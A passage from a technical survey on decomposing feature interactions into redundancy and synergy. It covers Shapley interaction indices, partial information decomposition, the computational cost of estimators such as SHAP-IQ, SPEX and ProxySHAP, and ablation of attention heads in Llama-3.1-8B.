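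The covariance of F with its conditional mean E[F | X_S] equals the variance of that mean, so the covariance score C_S is the familiar signed score, the dividend of S in the sensitivity game with conditional removal. In the example where the effects cancel, C is 0, but V is 3.75, or 36% of the total variance, so V does show that effects are present.

But we cannot tell from V where the interaction comes from. For the additive model x₁ + x₂, when x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.5, V is 0.75 and C is −1.5, although the model has no interaction and DIP's interaction surplus is zero. In the homework example, C is +0.75, so *InstaSHAP*'s rule would classify an additive effect as synergy.

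The same paper proves that, under conditional removal, Shapley values fully describe a function only if it has no interaction terms, and Faith-Shap of order k only if it has none above order k. Neither can distinguish synergistic from redundant interactions among the sets it leaves out.

Its synergy example is the interaction between hour and working day in bicycle rentals. An additive model had a normalised squared error of 17.4%, and adding low-order interactions reduced it to 6.2%. Its redundancy example is predicting tree species from altitude and soil type, which are correlated because some soils occur only at certain altitudes. Adding interactions raised accuracy from 72.4% to 82.2%. An additive model can represent additive effects however strongly the features correlate, so this improvement suggests that the model needed real interactions as well, and it doesn't show that the interactions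 were redundant.

### Comparing attributions across observations

Ittner, Bolikowski and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations*, start from Shapley values for many observations. They place a feature's values in a vector p_i, with one entry per observation, and the pair's interaction values in another vector p_ij. They then split p_i into three perpendicular parts:

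- The synergy part is the projection of p_i onto p_ij.
- The redundancy part is the projection of what remains onto the corresponding remainder for feature j.
- The independence part is whatever is left.

The squared lengths of the three parts, divided by that of p_i, add up to 100%. In a test with 1,000 observations, the model was sin(2πx₁)·sin(π(x₂ + x₃)) + x₄ + x₅, where x₃ was a copy of x₂. The method found that x₂ and x₃ were 100% redundant, x₁ was 100% synergistic with x₂, x₂ was 79% synergistic with x₁, and x₄ and x₅ were independent of all other features.

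This separates the parts well when a model uses both copies the same way. If the model ignored x₃, marginal removal would give x₃ a vector of zeros, and the method would find no redundancy between two identical features. Squaring also removes the sign of the correlation. In the homework example, marginal removal gives 25% redundancy, even though the dependence increases joint predictive power. For an OR or AND gate with independent fair bits, the formulas give each input 20% synergy and 80% independence. Ittner and colleagues therefore measure how similar two features' contributions are across the data, which is closer to source redundancy than to substitution.

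### What Shapley values mix together

In Mages and Rohner (2024), in *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality*, the same problem appears outside prediction. They ask how much attributes such as a company's region and industry account for inequality between companies. Grouping by region, by industry and by both gives three measurable amounts, which leave redundancy and synergy undetermined, as in PID. The Shapley value of the first attribute is

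φ(1) = Un₁ + ½Red + ½Syn

Mages and Rohner consider both the Shapley value and the pair's dividend insufficient for studying interactions, because large redundancy and synergy can cancel in the dividend and add up unnoticed in the Shapley value. Both scores are constant along the segment of nonnegative decompositions.

One way to separate redundancy from synergy is to define the union of two attributes as the least inequality that any dependence between them could produce while each attribute keeps its own relation to the outcome. Any inequality above that minimum is synergy. BROJA is based on a similar idea.

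Some decisions don't require the separation. In *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021) consider whether to add a feature to a set already selected. The decision depends on the feature's unique information plus its synergy with that set. This sum is the conditional mutual information, which can be computed without choosing a PID. But this sum doesn't show why the feature helps. If X₁ is equally informative with and without knowledge of X₂, X₂ may be irrelevant, or its redundancy and synergy with X₁ may cancel.

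Zheng and Raskutti propose MinShap, which keeps the Shapley framework but scores each feature by the smallest amount it adds to any coalition instead of the average. They consider a chain in which X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise, and the target is X₃ plus noise, where X₁ and each noise term have variance 1. X₁ and X₂ add nothing once X₃ is known, but their Shapley values are still ⅓ and ⅚, compared with 11/6 for X₃. MinShap gives X₁, X₂ and X₃ scores of 0, 0 and 1.

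This works if a feature that adds nothing to some coalition also adds nothing to any larger one, a condition Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity. XOR violates it because each bit adds nothing alone but determines the output once the other is known. MinShap would score both bits zero, although predicting the output requires both. It would also score two exact copies of a useful feature zero, so removing every feature with a score of zero could lose information.

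### Leaving redundancy out on purpose

Ay and colleagues deliberately leave redundancy out of their decomposition of information, which assigns no interaction to AND. The decomposition gives each set of inputs a single nonnegative amount, and these amounts sum to the total information. When the target is a copy of all the inputs, sets of two or more inputs receive zero. This resembles the identity property, but it is compatible with nonnegativity here because the decomposition has fewer terms than PID.

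This decomposition assigns the redundant information to the single inputs. Suppose the target Y is a fair coin flip and two inputs are both copies of it. Whichever input joins first receives the whole bit, so averaging over the two orders gives each input half a bit and the pair nothing. Now suppose the target consists of two independent parts with half a bit of entropy each, and each input reveals one part. Each input again receives half a bit and the pair nothing. Yet removing one input would lose no information in the first case and half of it in the second. The decomposition is a reasonable way to share credit, but it isn't intended to show which inputs are replaceable.

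### Three or more sources

With three sources, even the usual reading of the sign fails. Each PID atom counts towards the information of every coalition that can access it. Working through the signs in the dividend of the triple gives

m({1,2,3}) = π({123}) + π({1}{2}{3}) − Σ π({i}{jk}) − Σ π({ij}{ik}) − 2π({12}{13}{23})

where each sum covers three atoms. Information that only the three sources together provide has a plus sign, and so does information that each of them provides alone.

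The triple's dividend is +1 bit when the target is the parity of three fair bits, and also when all three sources and the target are copies of one fair coin (1 − 3 + 3 = 1), so it cannot distinguish the two cases. The dividends of the pairs can, since they are 0 for parity and −1 bit for copies. In general, though, even all the dividends together are not enough, because three sources have only seven nonempty coalitions, while their partial information decomposition has 18 atoms.

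DIP avoids this growth by comparing only two groups at a time. When the groups are {X₁} and {X₂, X₃}, the interaction surplus combines every interaction that involves X₁, including the three-way interaction.

### Splitting causal effects

Jansma applies the redundancy lattice to interventions instead of information. An intervention, written do(X_S = x), sets variables to chosen values regardless of what would normally determine them. The maximal causal effect of a coalition is the largest difference it can make to the average outcome:

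E(S) = max over x and x′ of E[Y | do(X_S = x)] − E[Y | do(X_S = x′)]

The effect that several coalitions share is the smallest of their maximal effects. Möbius inversion on the lattice then gives redundant, unique and synergistic effects. None of these is negative, because a coalition's maximal effect is at least as large as that of any smaller coalition it contains, and taking the minimum preserves this order.

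For a gate whose inputs are independently 1 with probability p, the effects are as follows.

| Gate | Redundant | Unique to X₁ | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − p | 0 | p |
| AND | p | 0 | 1 − p |
| XOR, for p up to ½ | 1 − 2p | 0 | 2p |
| Copy of X₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When p is low in an OR gate, the other input is usually 0, so setting either input to 1 usually changes the output. When p is high, the other input is usually 1, and turning the output off generally requires setting both inputs to 0. At p = ½, the signed score is 1 − ½ − ½ = 0, while Jansma's method gives ½ redundancy and ½ synergy.

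Intervening on one input breaks its correlation with another input if neither causes the other. In such cases the method, like marginal removal, responds to the mechanism and not to source redundancy. The result still depends on the surrounding state. In the cellular automaton rule 90, for example, each cell becomes the XOR of its two neighbours. The neighbours' control over the cell is fully synergistic if the cells are random, and fully redundant if all the cells are 0.

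Jansma also tested the method on a small sentiment classifier by adding words to 25 unfinished sentences such as "this movie is". Because words can raise or lower the score, Jansma defined the shared effect as the strongest signed effect that each word could achieve. "Horribly bad" showed strong negative redundancy, and "not bad" showed strong positive synergy with some negative redundancy. In "really bad", the effect was mostly unique to "bad".

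### Testing the minimum rule

Jansma notes that the minimum is a deliberately simple choice and that other definitions are possible. The choice matters a great deal for two variables because the three effects E({1}), E({2}) and E({1,2}) again leave one unknown. The next table compares the minimum with the smallest redundancy that keeps all the terms nonnegative, max(0, E({1}) + E({2}) − E({1,2})).

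| System | Effects alone | Joint effect | Redundancy and synergy, minimum rule | Redundancy and synergy, smallest redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, p = ¼ | ¾, ¾ | 1 | ¾, ¼ | ½, 0 |
| OR, p = ½ | ½, ½ | 1 | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | ½, ½ | 1 | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| Two separate reactions | 10/11, 1/11 | 1 | 1/11, 1/11 | 0, 0 |

The last row comes from Jansma's model of two chemicals that form the same product, with the reaction between them switched off. Each chemical then contributes separately, at rates of 10 and 1, yet the minimum rule yields both redundancy and synergy. Under this rule, the weaker cause never has a unique effect. The sentiment results have the same weakness. If "horribly" and "bad" each lowered the score by 3 and together lowered it by 6, the rule would give a redundancy of −3 and a synergy of −3, even though the two words' effects just add up.

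Defining redundancy as the minimum of the features' predictive powers gives ½ redundancy and ½ synergy in both cases of König and colleagues' example, even though one case is a plain sum of independent features. The smallest-redundancy rule gives zero redundancy and zero synergy in both cases, which is correct for the sum but misses the interaction and the correlation in the other case.

Neither rule can distinguish the OR gate at p = ½ from the average of two bits, because both use only the maximal effect of each coalition. The individual interventions do distinguish them, since once x₁ is 1, changing x₂ from 0 to 1 has no effect on the OR gate but raises the average by ½. This comparison shows whether one input can replace the other, but taking the maximum discards it.

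## The cost of computing each decomposition

The worked examples so far have two to four features, but a film review can have 500 words, and every extra word doubles the number of coalitions. An analyst may have to run the model on the coalitions, transform the resulting values into interactions, and estimate probability distributions. For dividends and Shapley interaction indices, running the model takes the most computation. Functional ANOVA with conditional removal also requires a distribution for every coalition. Partial information decomposition requires distributions too, and its lattice grows so fast that even the transformation becomes unmanageable at six sources.

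### Counting calls and subtractions

With baseline removal, a complete table of values takes 2ⁿ model calls. Applying the signed formula to each coalition separately would involve 3ⁿ terms in total, but a fast subset transform needs only n·2^(n−1) subtractions. The transform processes one feature at a time. It updates the entry for every coalition that contains the feature by subtracting the current entry for the same coalition without it.

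In the house-price game, the entry for all three features starts at 330. The pass for latitude changes it to 330 − 260 = 70, the pass for longitude to 70 − 10 = 60, and the pass for income to 60 − 70 = −10, which is the triple's dividend. The three passes take twelve subtractions in total and produce all the other dividends too.

| Features or sources | Model calls | Subtractions | Antichains |
|---|---|---|---|
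| 3 | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| 5 | 32 | 80 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 64 | 192 | 7,828,352 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 | more than 10⁷⁵ |

The last entry is a lower bound. Ten sources form 252 five-member coalitions. None of these contains another, so any set of them is an antichain.

Butler and colleagues needed about 1.7 seconds on a data-centre GPU to measure the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter model once with some of its attention heads switched off. At that rate, measuring all the coalitions of 20 heads would take about three weeks, and those of 30 heads about 58 years. By comparison, the ten million subtractions for 20 heads take a fraction of a second.

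### Sampling coalitions

The older method for estimating SII samples random orderings of the features and computes a pair's discrete derivative only when the two features are adjacent. With 14 features, each ordering therefore updates the estimates for only 13 of the 91 pairs, and each derivative needs up to four model calls.

SHAP-IQ makes better use of each call. Every discrete derivative is a signed sum of coalition values, so we can collect the terms of an index by coalition:

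score(S) = Σ w(T,S)·v(T), summed over all T ⊆ N

The weight w depends only on the sizes of T, S and their overlap. The value v(T) is the same whichever set S we are scoring, so a single model call can update every score at once. The procedure, which first subtracts v(∅) from all values, has three steps:

1. Evaluate all the smallest and largest coalitions, going as far towards the middle sizes as the budget sensibly allows.
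2. Draw coalitions of the remaining sizes at random, with known probabilities.
3. For each draw, call the model once, multiply the value by w(T,S), divide by the probability of drawing T, and add the result to a running average for every S.

The sampling method requires no assumption about the structure of the game. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that the estimates are correct on average and converge to the true scores. With K draws, the probability of an error larger than ε is at most σ²/(Kε²), where σ² is the variance of a single draw. For k-SII and Shapley-Taylor, the estimated scores also add up to the right total.

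The SHAP-IQ paper tests its method on film-review sentences of 14 words, photographs divided into 14 regions, and synthetic games with 30 features. SHAP-IQ was clearly more accurate than sampling random orders for both SII and Shapley-Taylor. For Faith-Shap, regression was more accurate on the language model and SHAP-IQ on the synthetic games. A version of SHAP-IQ that kept only the first step, with no random draws, did surprisingly well.

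The weakness of this kind of sampling is noise at higher orders. Thies and colleagues analyse a version that draws every coalition size equally often. If V is the largest absolute value in the game and m the number of draws, the variance of a Shapley value is at most of order V²·log(n)/m. For an SII score of order k ≥ 2, the bound grows as

V²·n^(k−1)/m

and they prove matching lower bounds. With 100 features, going from pairs to triples therefore takes about 100 times as many draws for the same guarantee. The bound depends on the size of the model's output, so a small interaction in a large output is hard to detect.

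Drawing coalitions in proportion to the weights for one particular set S avoids the growth with n and gives a variance of at most 4^k·V²/m. But those draws suit only S, so this method loses SHAP-IQ's advantage of using each call for every set.

### Regression

Regression finds the scores that best predict a sample of coalition values, rather than averaging. It uses the least-squares form of either Faith-Shap or, in KernelSHAP-IQ, SII.

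The fit gives the exact scores when the sample includes every coalition, although for SII above order 2 this is still a conjecture. When the sample has fewer coalitions, higher-order effects act as noise, so the fit works well to the extent that low-order terms describe the game.

The number of unknowns limits the use of regression. An explanation of 100 features has 5,050 scores up to order 2 and 166,750 up to order 3, and an ordinary regression needs at least as many sampled coalitions as scores for a unique answer. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing time of an order-k regression is about n^(2k) times the number of samples, which they consider prohibitively slow from order 2 upwards.

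OddSHAP is a regression method for single features that needs less computation. Any game is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when we swap the kept and removed features, and an even part, which does not. Shapley values depend only on the odd part. Practitioners already sampled every coalition together with its complement, which helps because it separates the two parts, so errors in fitting the even part no longer affect the result.

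OddSHAP fits only the odd part, using selected odd-order Fourier terms. Across eight benchmarks with 14 to 101 features, it had the best average rank of eleven estimators at about 100 model calls per feature. On the largest benchmark, its mean squared error was 0.13, compared with 0.56 for the runner-up.

The trick of discarding the even part does not work for pairs. In the conversion formulas that Butler and colleagues list, the SII score of a pair depends only on Fourier terms of even order, all of which this discards.

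### Sparse transforms

Sampling and regression both store a score for every feature set whose size is at most the chosen order. If only a few interactions are large, searching for them directly may take less computation.

*Learning to Understand*, by Kang and colleagues, gives an algorithm for games with K nonzero dividends. Under certain assumptions, the number of model calls grows as K·n and the computing time as K·n². If no interaction involves more than t features, the number of calls grows only as K·t·log n, a result that uses group testing, the method of finding a few infected people by testing pooled samples. A version of the algorithm tolerates noise in theory, but the group later found that noise made the approach fail in practice. *Unlocking the Game* (Mohammadi, Tiddi and Ten Teije, 2025) also estimates dividends directly, with a polynomial-time algorithm that picks out the significant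 high-order ones.

SPEX searches for large Fourier coefficients instead, and chooses its masks so that the outputs reveal which features belong to each one:

1. Draw eight random masks and form all 256 combinations of them. A small Fourier transform of the model's outputs on these masks gives 256 numbers, each of which is the sum of many coefficients of the full game. If few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient.
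2. Shift all the masks by switching a chosen group of features from kept to removed or back. This reverses the sign of a coefficient if the group contains an odd number of the features in its set. Switching "never" alone reverses the coefficient for "never" and "fails", while switching both words leaves it unchanged.
3. Take the shifts from a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code. The pattern of sign changes then spells out the features in the set, even if noise corrupts some of the signs.
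4. Do this for three independent draws of the initial masks. Subtract each coefficient found from the other sums that contain it, which exposes further coefficients, and repeat until no more appear.

The number of calls is about 3 · 256 · t · log₂ n, where t is the number of errors the code can correct, which is roughly the largest interaction order it can find. With t = 5 and n = 1,000 features, this is about 38,000 calls, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coalitions.

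Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. On inputs too long for other interaction methods, SPEX reconstructed the model's outputs up to about 20% better than methods that score single features. On short inputs, it was about as faithful as the interaction indices, whose running time rose steeply with input length.

In one of the question-answering datasets, people had marked the sentences needed for each answer. SPEX recovered these sentences more often than third-order Faith-Shap did. In an example with 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction SPEX found was exactly the three marked sentences.

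Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to a trick version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini, an older model, answered wrongly 92% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which fits their suspicion that the model had overlearned the familiar version.

SPEX fixes all its masks in advance and can fail if the game is not sparse. It also needs tens of thousands of calls, which is too many for a large model.

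### Trees that learn the game

ProxySPEX needs fewer calls because it assumes hierarchy as well as sparsity. Hierarchy means that if a set of features has a large Fourier coefficient, many of its subsets do too.

Butler and colleagues measured this on 20 inputs from each of two tasks, sentiment classification and image captioning. They listed the largest coefficients that SPEX had found and calculated, for each feature set on the list, the share of its subsets with one feature fewer that were also listed. This share averaged above 80%. A stricter measure, which requires every subset to be on the list, fell somewhat as the list grew.

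Some of this hierarchy may come from the Fourier basis. The unanimity game on four features has only one nonzero dividend, but its 16 Fourier coefficients are equally large, so it would count as perfectly hierarchical. This doesn't matter for finding interactions, but high hierarchy scores don't show that a model builds complex interactions out of simpler ones.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the model on random masks that keep each feature with probability one half.
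2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the previous ones.
3. Read the Fourier coefficients off the trees, starting at the leaves. At each split, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients for a set gives the coefficient without the splitting feature, and half their difference gives the coefficient with it.
4. Keep the largest coefficients, of which about 200 are usually enough, and refit them to the data if this improves the predictions.

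Trees suit hierarchical games because they grow greedily. A split on "never" improves the fit if the word matters by itself, and splits below it can then capture its interaction with "fails". In a pure parity of five features, no first split improves the fit. Accordingly, the trees did poorly on synthetic games made of ten random fifth-order Fourier terms and no lower-order ones.

Butler and colleagues mainly compared against LASSO, a linear regression that sets small coefficients to zero and gives each feature one additive score. The inputs were film reviews and passages of 256 to 512 words, sets of 64 to 128 sentences, and images with captions. LASSO is a stronger baseline than Shapley values, which often had an R² below zero on such inputs, meaning they predicted worse than a constant. The experiments allowed between 2 and 8 times n·log₂ n model calls, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features,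 and measured R² on 1,000 new masks per input.

ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO on average. It kept improving as the number of calls rose, while LASSO stopped improving. SPEX became competitive with LASSO only at the larger call counts.

On the sentiment and captioning tasks, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. Fitting the trees takes time, so the overall speed-up was only about 3 times for the small sentiment model and 5 times for the larger image model. The speed-up should be greater for slower models, because calls take up more of the running time.

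The same approach works when the features are training examples. Butler and colleagues reused the results of 300,000 earlier training runs, each on a random half of 50,000 images, to find interactions between images. Near-duplicates showed up as redundant. At this scale, almost all the computation is in the training runs, which someone else had already done.

### Exact scores from approximate trees

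Step 3 of ProxySPEX can produce up to 4^d coefficients for a tree of depth d, or about a million at depth 10. In practice, the trees must therefore stay shallow. ProxySHAP, from Thies and colleagues, avoids this by computing the interaction index directly from the leaves.

A coalition reaches a leaf if it contains every feature in a set R and none of the features in a set L. If the leaf's prediction is c, it contributes c ∏_{i∈R} xᵢ ∏_{i∈L} (1 − xᵢ) to the game, where xᵢ is 1 if feature i is in the coalition and 0 otherwise. Multiplying this out gives a dividend of c or −c for the union of R with each subset of L, so a leaf with ten features in L produces 1,024 dividends.

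An index such as SII, however, assigns a share that depends only on the size of a set, so all subsets of the same size can go into one term, leaving at most 11 terms. Scoring an interaction exactly then takes a single pass through each tree, and two features have a nonzero score only if they appear together on some path from root to leaf. The same method works for any index that is a weighted sum of dividends, including Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and Banzhaf.

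These scores are exact for the trees but not for the model. To correct the difference, ProxySHAP can apply SHAP-IQ's sampling to the errors, v minus the trees' prediction, and add the result. The errors are usually much smaller than v, so the sampling is less noisy, but its variance still grows as n^(k−1). (The same coalitions serve to fit the trees and to correct them, which the variance bound strictly doesn't cover, though reusing them worked better in practice.)

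Thies and colleagues found that the correction reliably improved Shapley values, helped with pairs in small and medium-sized games, and often made higher orders worse. They recommend it when there are fewer than 30 features or the number of calls is far above n^(k−1).

Their benchmark covers 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and image–text pairs. For games with up to 25 features, they compared the estimates with exact scores from exhaustive evaluation. For larger games, they mostly used models whose structure makes it possible to compute exact scores. ProxySHAP's errors were lower, often by orders of magnitude, than those of ProxySPEX, previously the best method with few calls, and KernelSHAP-IQ, previously the best with many. ProxySHAP also handled more than 1,000 features.

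Many of the tabular models were boosted trees, which favours a tree-based method like ProxySHAP. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that ProxySHAP kept its advantage on transformers, graph networks and synthetic games. A simple regression on AND terms was sometimes better than the trees, but it becomes impractical with many features.

One of the harder tests used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. Each input had 60 to 72 features, counting both image patches and words. Exact scores were not available, so the researchers checked how the output changed as they inserted or deleted the features ranked highest. ProxySHAP without the correction did best for its running time. With the correction, it took about ten times as long and did no better.

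### Tensor networks for graphs

If the features are the nodes of a graph, such as the atoms in a molecule, the graph indicates which features are likely to interact. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, store the 2ⁿ values of a game as a tensor network, which has one small table for each node, connected along the edges of the graph. A number χ limits how much information can pass along each edge. The table for a node with three neighbours holds 2χ³ numbers, or 128 if χ is 4, so the size of the network grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

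After fitting the network to a sample of masked graphs, we can compute Shapley values without calling the model again. If we keep every node with the same probability p, the average effect of adding one node is a polynomial in p of degree at most n − 1, so n evaluations of the network determine it. The Shapley value is the average of this polynomial over p from 0 to 1. We can compute SII scores from the network in a similar way.

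On molecular benchmarks, the estimates had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the exact Shapley values with as few as 50 model calls, 10 to 100 times fewer than SHAP-IQ needed. Cosine similarity ignores scale, so this shows that the relative sizes were right but doesn't show whether the absolute sizes were. The method assumes that interactions are mostly local. If two distant parts of a molecule interact in complicated ways, the information about that interaction has to pass through the edges between them, and χ must be larger.

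### Conditional distributions and additive models

Every estimator so far requires a value function that we can evaluate. With marginal removal, averaging over 100 draws multiplies the computation by 100, and conditional removal also needs distributions that we don't know.

Averaging over the data points that share the kept values becomes impractical as more features are kept, because too few points match. Dividing each of eight features into ten bands gives 100 million combinations, and the California housing data has about 20,000 districts. One alternative is to train a generative model that fills in missing features. Another is to train a single network on randomly masked inputs to predict the original model's output. With squared error as the loss, the network's ideal prediction is the conditional mean, so one network can replace 2ⁿ separate models.

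Either way, the values contain estimation errors as well as sampling noise, and an ANOVA term for k features combines 2^k values. A small apparent interaction may come only from an error in the estimated distribution. More data or a better conditional model can reduce this error, but more model calls do not.

The bottleneck in generalized ANOVA is different: solving a linear system. For the system that Ferrere and colleagues use with binary inputs, the number of steps in Gaussian elimination is proportional to the cube of 2ⁿ. That is about a billion steps for ten features and 10¹⁸ for twenty.

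Analysts can reduce the computation by assuming from the start that there are no high-order terms. They fit an additive model with main effects and some pairwise interactions, either to the data or to another model's predictions, and then purify it to make the terms unique. For 100 features, this means 100 curves and up to 4,950 pairwise tables. With 32 bands per feature, the tables have about five million cells in total, far more than most datasets can fill, so analysts usually select a few promising pairs first.

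Once the additive model is trained, explaining a prediction only requires looking up its terms. The model's error on new data indicates how much the missing terms matter, although poor training can also increase this error.

### Inverting the redundancy lattice

Earlier software for partial information decomposition built the redundancy lattice and then solved for the atoms from the bottom up, which in practice worked only for up to three sources. In *The Fast Möbius Transform*, Jansma, Mediano and Rosas (2024) found a closed formula for the lattice's Möbius function, which supplies the signs in the inversion.

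An equivalent way to state it uses access. Take two antichains with α ≤ β, and let D be the collection of coalitions that give access to the information in α but not to that in β. Then

μ(α,β) = (−1)^|D| if no coalition in D contains another, and 0 otherwise

For two sources, let β be {12}, the synergy. If α is {1}, D contains only the coalition {1}, so the sign is −1. If α is {1}{2}, D contains {1} and {2}, so the sign is +1. These are the signs in I₁₂ − I₁ − I₂ + I∩({1}{2}). For three sources, with α = {1}{2}{3} and β = {123}, D contains both {1} and {12}, so the formula for the top synergy atom has no term for the redundancy of the three single sources.

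The top atom depends only on redundancies among coalitions with at most one source missing. There are 2ⁿ such redundancies for n sources, so computing the atom for six sources takes 64 values instead of millions.

Jansma and colleagues computed the complete table of signs for five sources in less than an hour on a laptop. Only about 0.5% of the entries are nonzero, so the table takes up less than 400 kilobytes. They estimate that the table for six sources would take up more than 400 gigabytes.

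The formula gives the signs but not the redundancy values they multiply. A full decomposition of five sources still needs a redundancy value for each of the 7,579 antichains, and how hard these are to compute depends on the measure. Some measures require a separate calculation from the joint distribution for each antichain. BROJA applies only to two sources.

MMI is the easy case, because the redundancy of several coalitions is the smallest of their mutual informations. Five sources have 31 nonempty coalitions, so 31 mutual informations determine every atom, and we can compute the atoms without the lattice. We sort the 31 numbers and take the gaps between neighbours, starting from zero. Each gap is an atom shared by all the coalitions whose mutual information lies above it. All other atoms are zero.

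In the largest application, Jansma and colleagues used MMI and data from 8,000 locations to decompose the information that five frequency bands of brain activity carry about how brain regions are organised. Computing all 7,579 atoms took under a minute, and 27 were statistically significant before any correction for multiple comparisons. But with five frequency bands, MMI allows at most 31 nonzero atoms whatever the data, so the small number of significant atoms reflects the measure as well as the brain.

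### Estimating information from data

Every redundancy measure also needs estimates of mutual information or of the joint distribution. Five binary sources and a binary target have 64 joint states, which 8,000 samples can cover. If each variable has ten possible values, there are a million joint states, too many for 8,000 samples to cover.

Small samples also create false synergy. With N samples of independent variables, the usual estimate of I(X;Y) is too high by about

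(|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1)/(2N·ln 2) bits

where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of possible values. For 1,000 samples and a binary target, this is 0.0007 bits for one binary source but 0.022 bits for five together, since five bits have 32 joint states. Five coin flips unrelated to the target would therefore appear to carry a little information jointly that they lack individually.

The usual way to handle many features is to decompose only small groups. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs with four atoms each and 161,700 triples with 18 atoms each. One can decompose a random subsample of the triples instead of all of them. Decomposing pairs misses any synergy that needs three sources, such as the parity of three bits, and decomposing a random subsample of triples reveals it only if the subsample includes the right triple.

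Another option is to compare one feature with all the others as a group, as DIP does, but the group is then a single source with very many possible values.

Continuous variables need other estimators. Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues note in *DIPHINE* (2026) that nearest-neighbour methods work well only in low dimensions, and that some neural methods need exponentially large datasets to be accurate. Their estimator applies to an extension of PID that decomposes the information two variables carry about their own next states. This extension has 16 atoms because it pairs each of four types of information in the current states (redundant, unique to the first variable, unique to the second, and synergistic) with each of the same four types in the next states.

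With MMI, these atoms depend on nine mutual informations. DIPHINE trains one diffusion network, which learns to remove noise from data, and estimates all nine with it by masking different variables. Möbius inversion then computes the atoms by adding and subtracting these estimates, so their errors accumulate. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues prove that the atom for synergy on both sides is the hardest to estimate. A neural estimator allows the decomposition to be applied to continuous data, but the choice of redundancy measure remains open and the lattice is just as large.

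### Costs side by side

The sizes below are rough, and depend on how long one model call takes.

| Method | Main cost | Structure assumed | Practical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact dividends and indices | 2ⁿ model calls | None | 20 to 25 features |
| SHAP-IQ | Many calls at higher orders, because variance grows as n^(k−1) | None | 20 to 30 features |
| KernelSHAP-IQ | A regression with one unknown per set | Low-order terms describe most of the game | Tens of features, for pairs |
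| SPEX | Tens of thousands of calls | Few large Fourier coefficients, mostly of order 5 or less | About 1,000 features |
| ProxySPEX | Thousands of calls and fitting trees | Sparse and hierarchical Fourier coefficients | Hundreds of features |
| ProxySHAP | Calls, fitting trees and an optional correction | Trees approximate the game well | More than 1,000 features, for pairs |
| TN-SHAP-G | Training a tensor network, with as few as 50 calls | Mostly local interactions on a graph | Molecules |
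| ANOVA, conditional removal | A conditional mean for every coalition | Enough data to learn these means | About ten features, for all terms |
| ANOVA, fitted additive model | Training one model | Few interactions above pairs | Hundreds of features, with selected pairs |
| PID, full lattice | A redundancy value at every antichain | Enough data for the joint distribution | Five sources |
| PID, pairs only | n(n−1)/2 small decompositions | No important synergy among three or more | Hundreds of features |

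## Experiments on language models and their internal components

The players of a game can also be parts of the model. The analyst leaves the prompt unchanged, switches off some components and measures how the output changes. Information-theoretic studies usually record the components' activity while the model runs normally, then decompose the information in the recordings. Researchers have tried both approaches on language models, mostly in 2026.

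### Components as players

A transformer, the standard kind of language model, processes text in layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In mixture-of-experts models, many smaller networks called experts replace the feed-forward network, and only a few of them run for each token. The simplest way to remove a head or an expert is to set its output to zero, which is called ablation.

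Ablation is baseline removal applied inside the network, so the choice of baseline matters too. Suppose an attention head outputs nearly the same vector for every text. Training has adapted the later layers to that vector, so setting it to zero may ruin the model's answers, whereas replacing it with its average would change almost nothing. A zero baseline therefore makes the head look important, even though it carries almost no information about the prompt.

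The score also depends on all the computation after the ablated component. Heads in the same layer do not use each other's outputs, so any interaction between them must arise in a later step. Heads in different layers can interact more directly, because the later one may use the earlier one's output.

### Attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX, their tree-based method for finding large Fourier coefficients, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each. They studied the first three layers, three middle layers (14 to 16) and the last three as separate games, each with 96 heads as players. The value of a coalition was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. They measured this accuracy for 5,000 random coalitions per group, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

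The researchers tested the fitted interactions by using them to prune the model. A solver searched for the coalition of a given size with the highest predicted accuracy, and the researchers tested that coalition on 111 new questions. They compared it with the coalition chosen by LASSO, which scores heads individually, and with the best of 5,000 random coalitions of the same size. The heads that ProxySPEX selected gave the highest accuracy in each group of layers and at each size. With 111 questions, however, the standard error of an accuracy near 60% is almost 5 percentage points, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

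Butler and colleagues also split the Fourier energy, the variance across random coalitions, into effects of single heads, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. Interactions made up a much larger share of the energy in the deeper layers, and most of the increase came from interactions between heads in the same layer.

After ablating some heads of a layer, the researchers scaled up the outputs of the others to compensate, which can itself create interactions. Suppose a layer had two heads contributing a and b. Keeping only the first would give 2a, and keeping only the second would give 2b. The pair's dividend would then be (a + b) − 2a − 2b = −(a + b), even though the heads' contributions add. With 32 heads per layer and about half of them kept, this effect amounts to about 3% of the variance from such additive contributions, so it probably matters little.

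Using accuracy as the value function may matter more, because accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong. Two ablations that each slightly reduce the right answer's margin over the alternatives may therefore change the answer together even if neither does alone. A smoother value function, such as the log-probability of the right answer, would show whether the interactions in deep layers persist without this threshold.

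### Sparse autoencoder features

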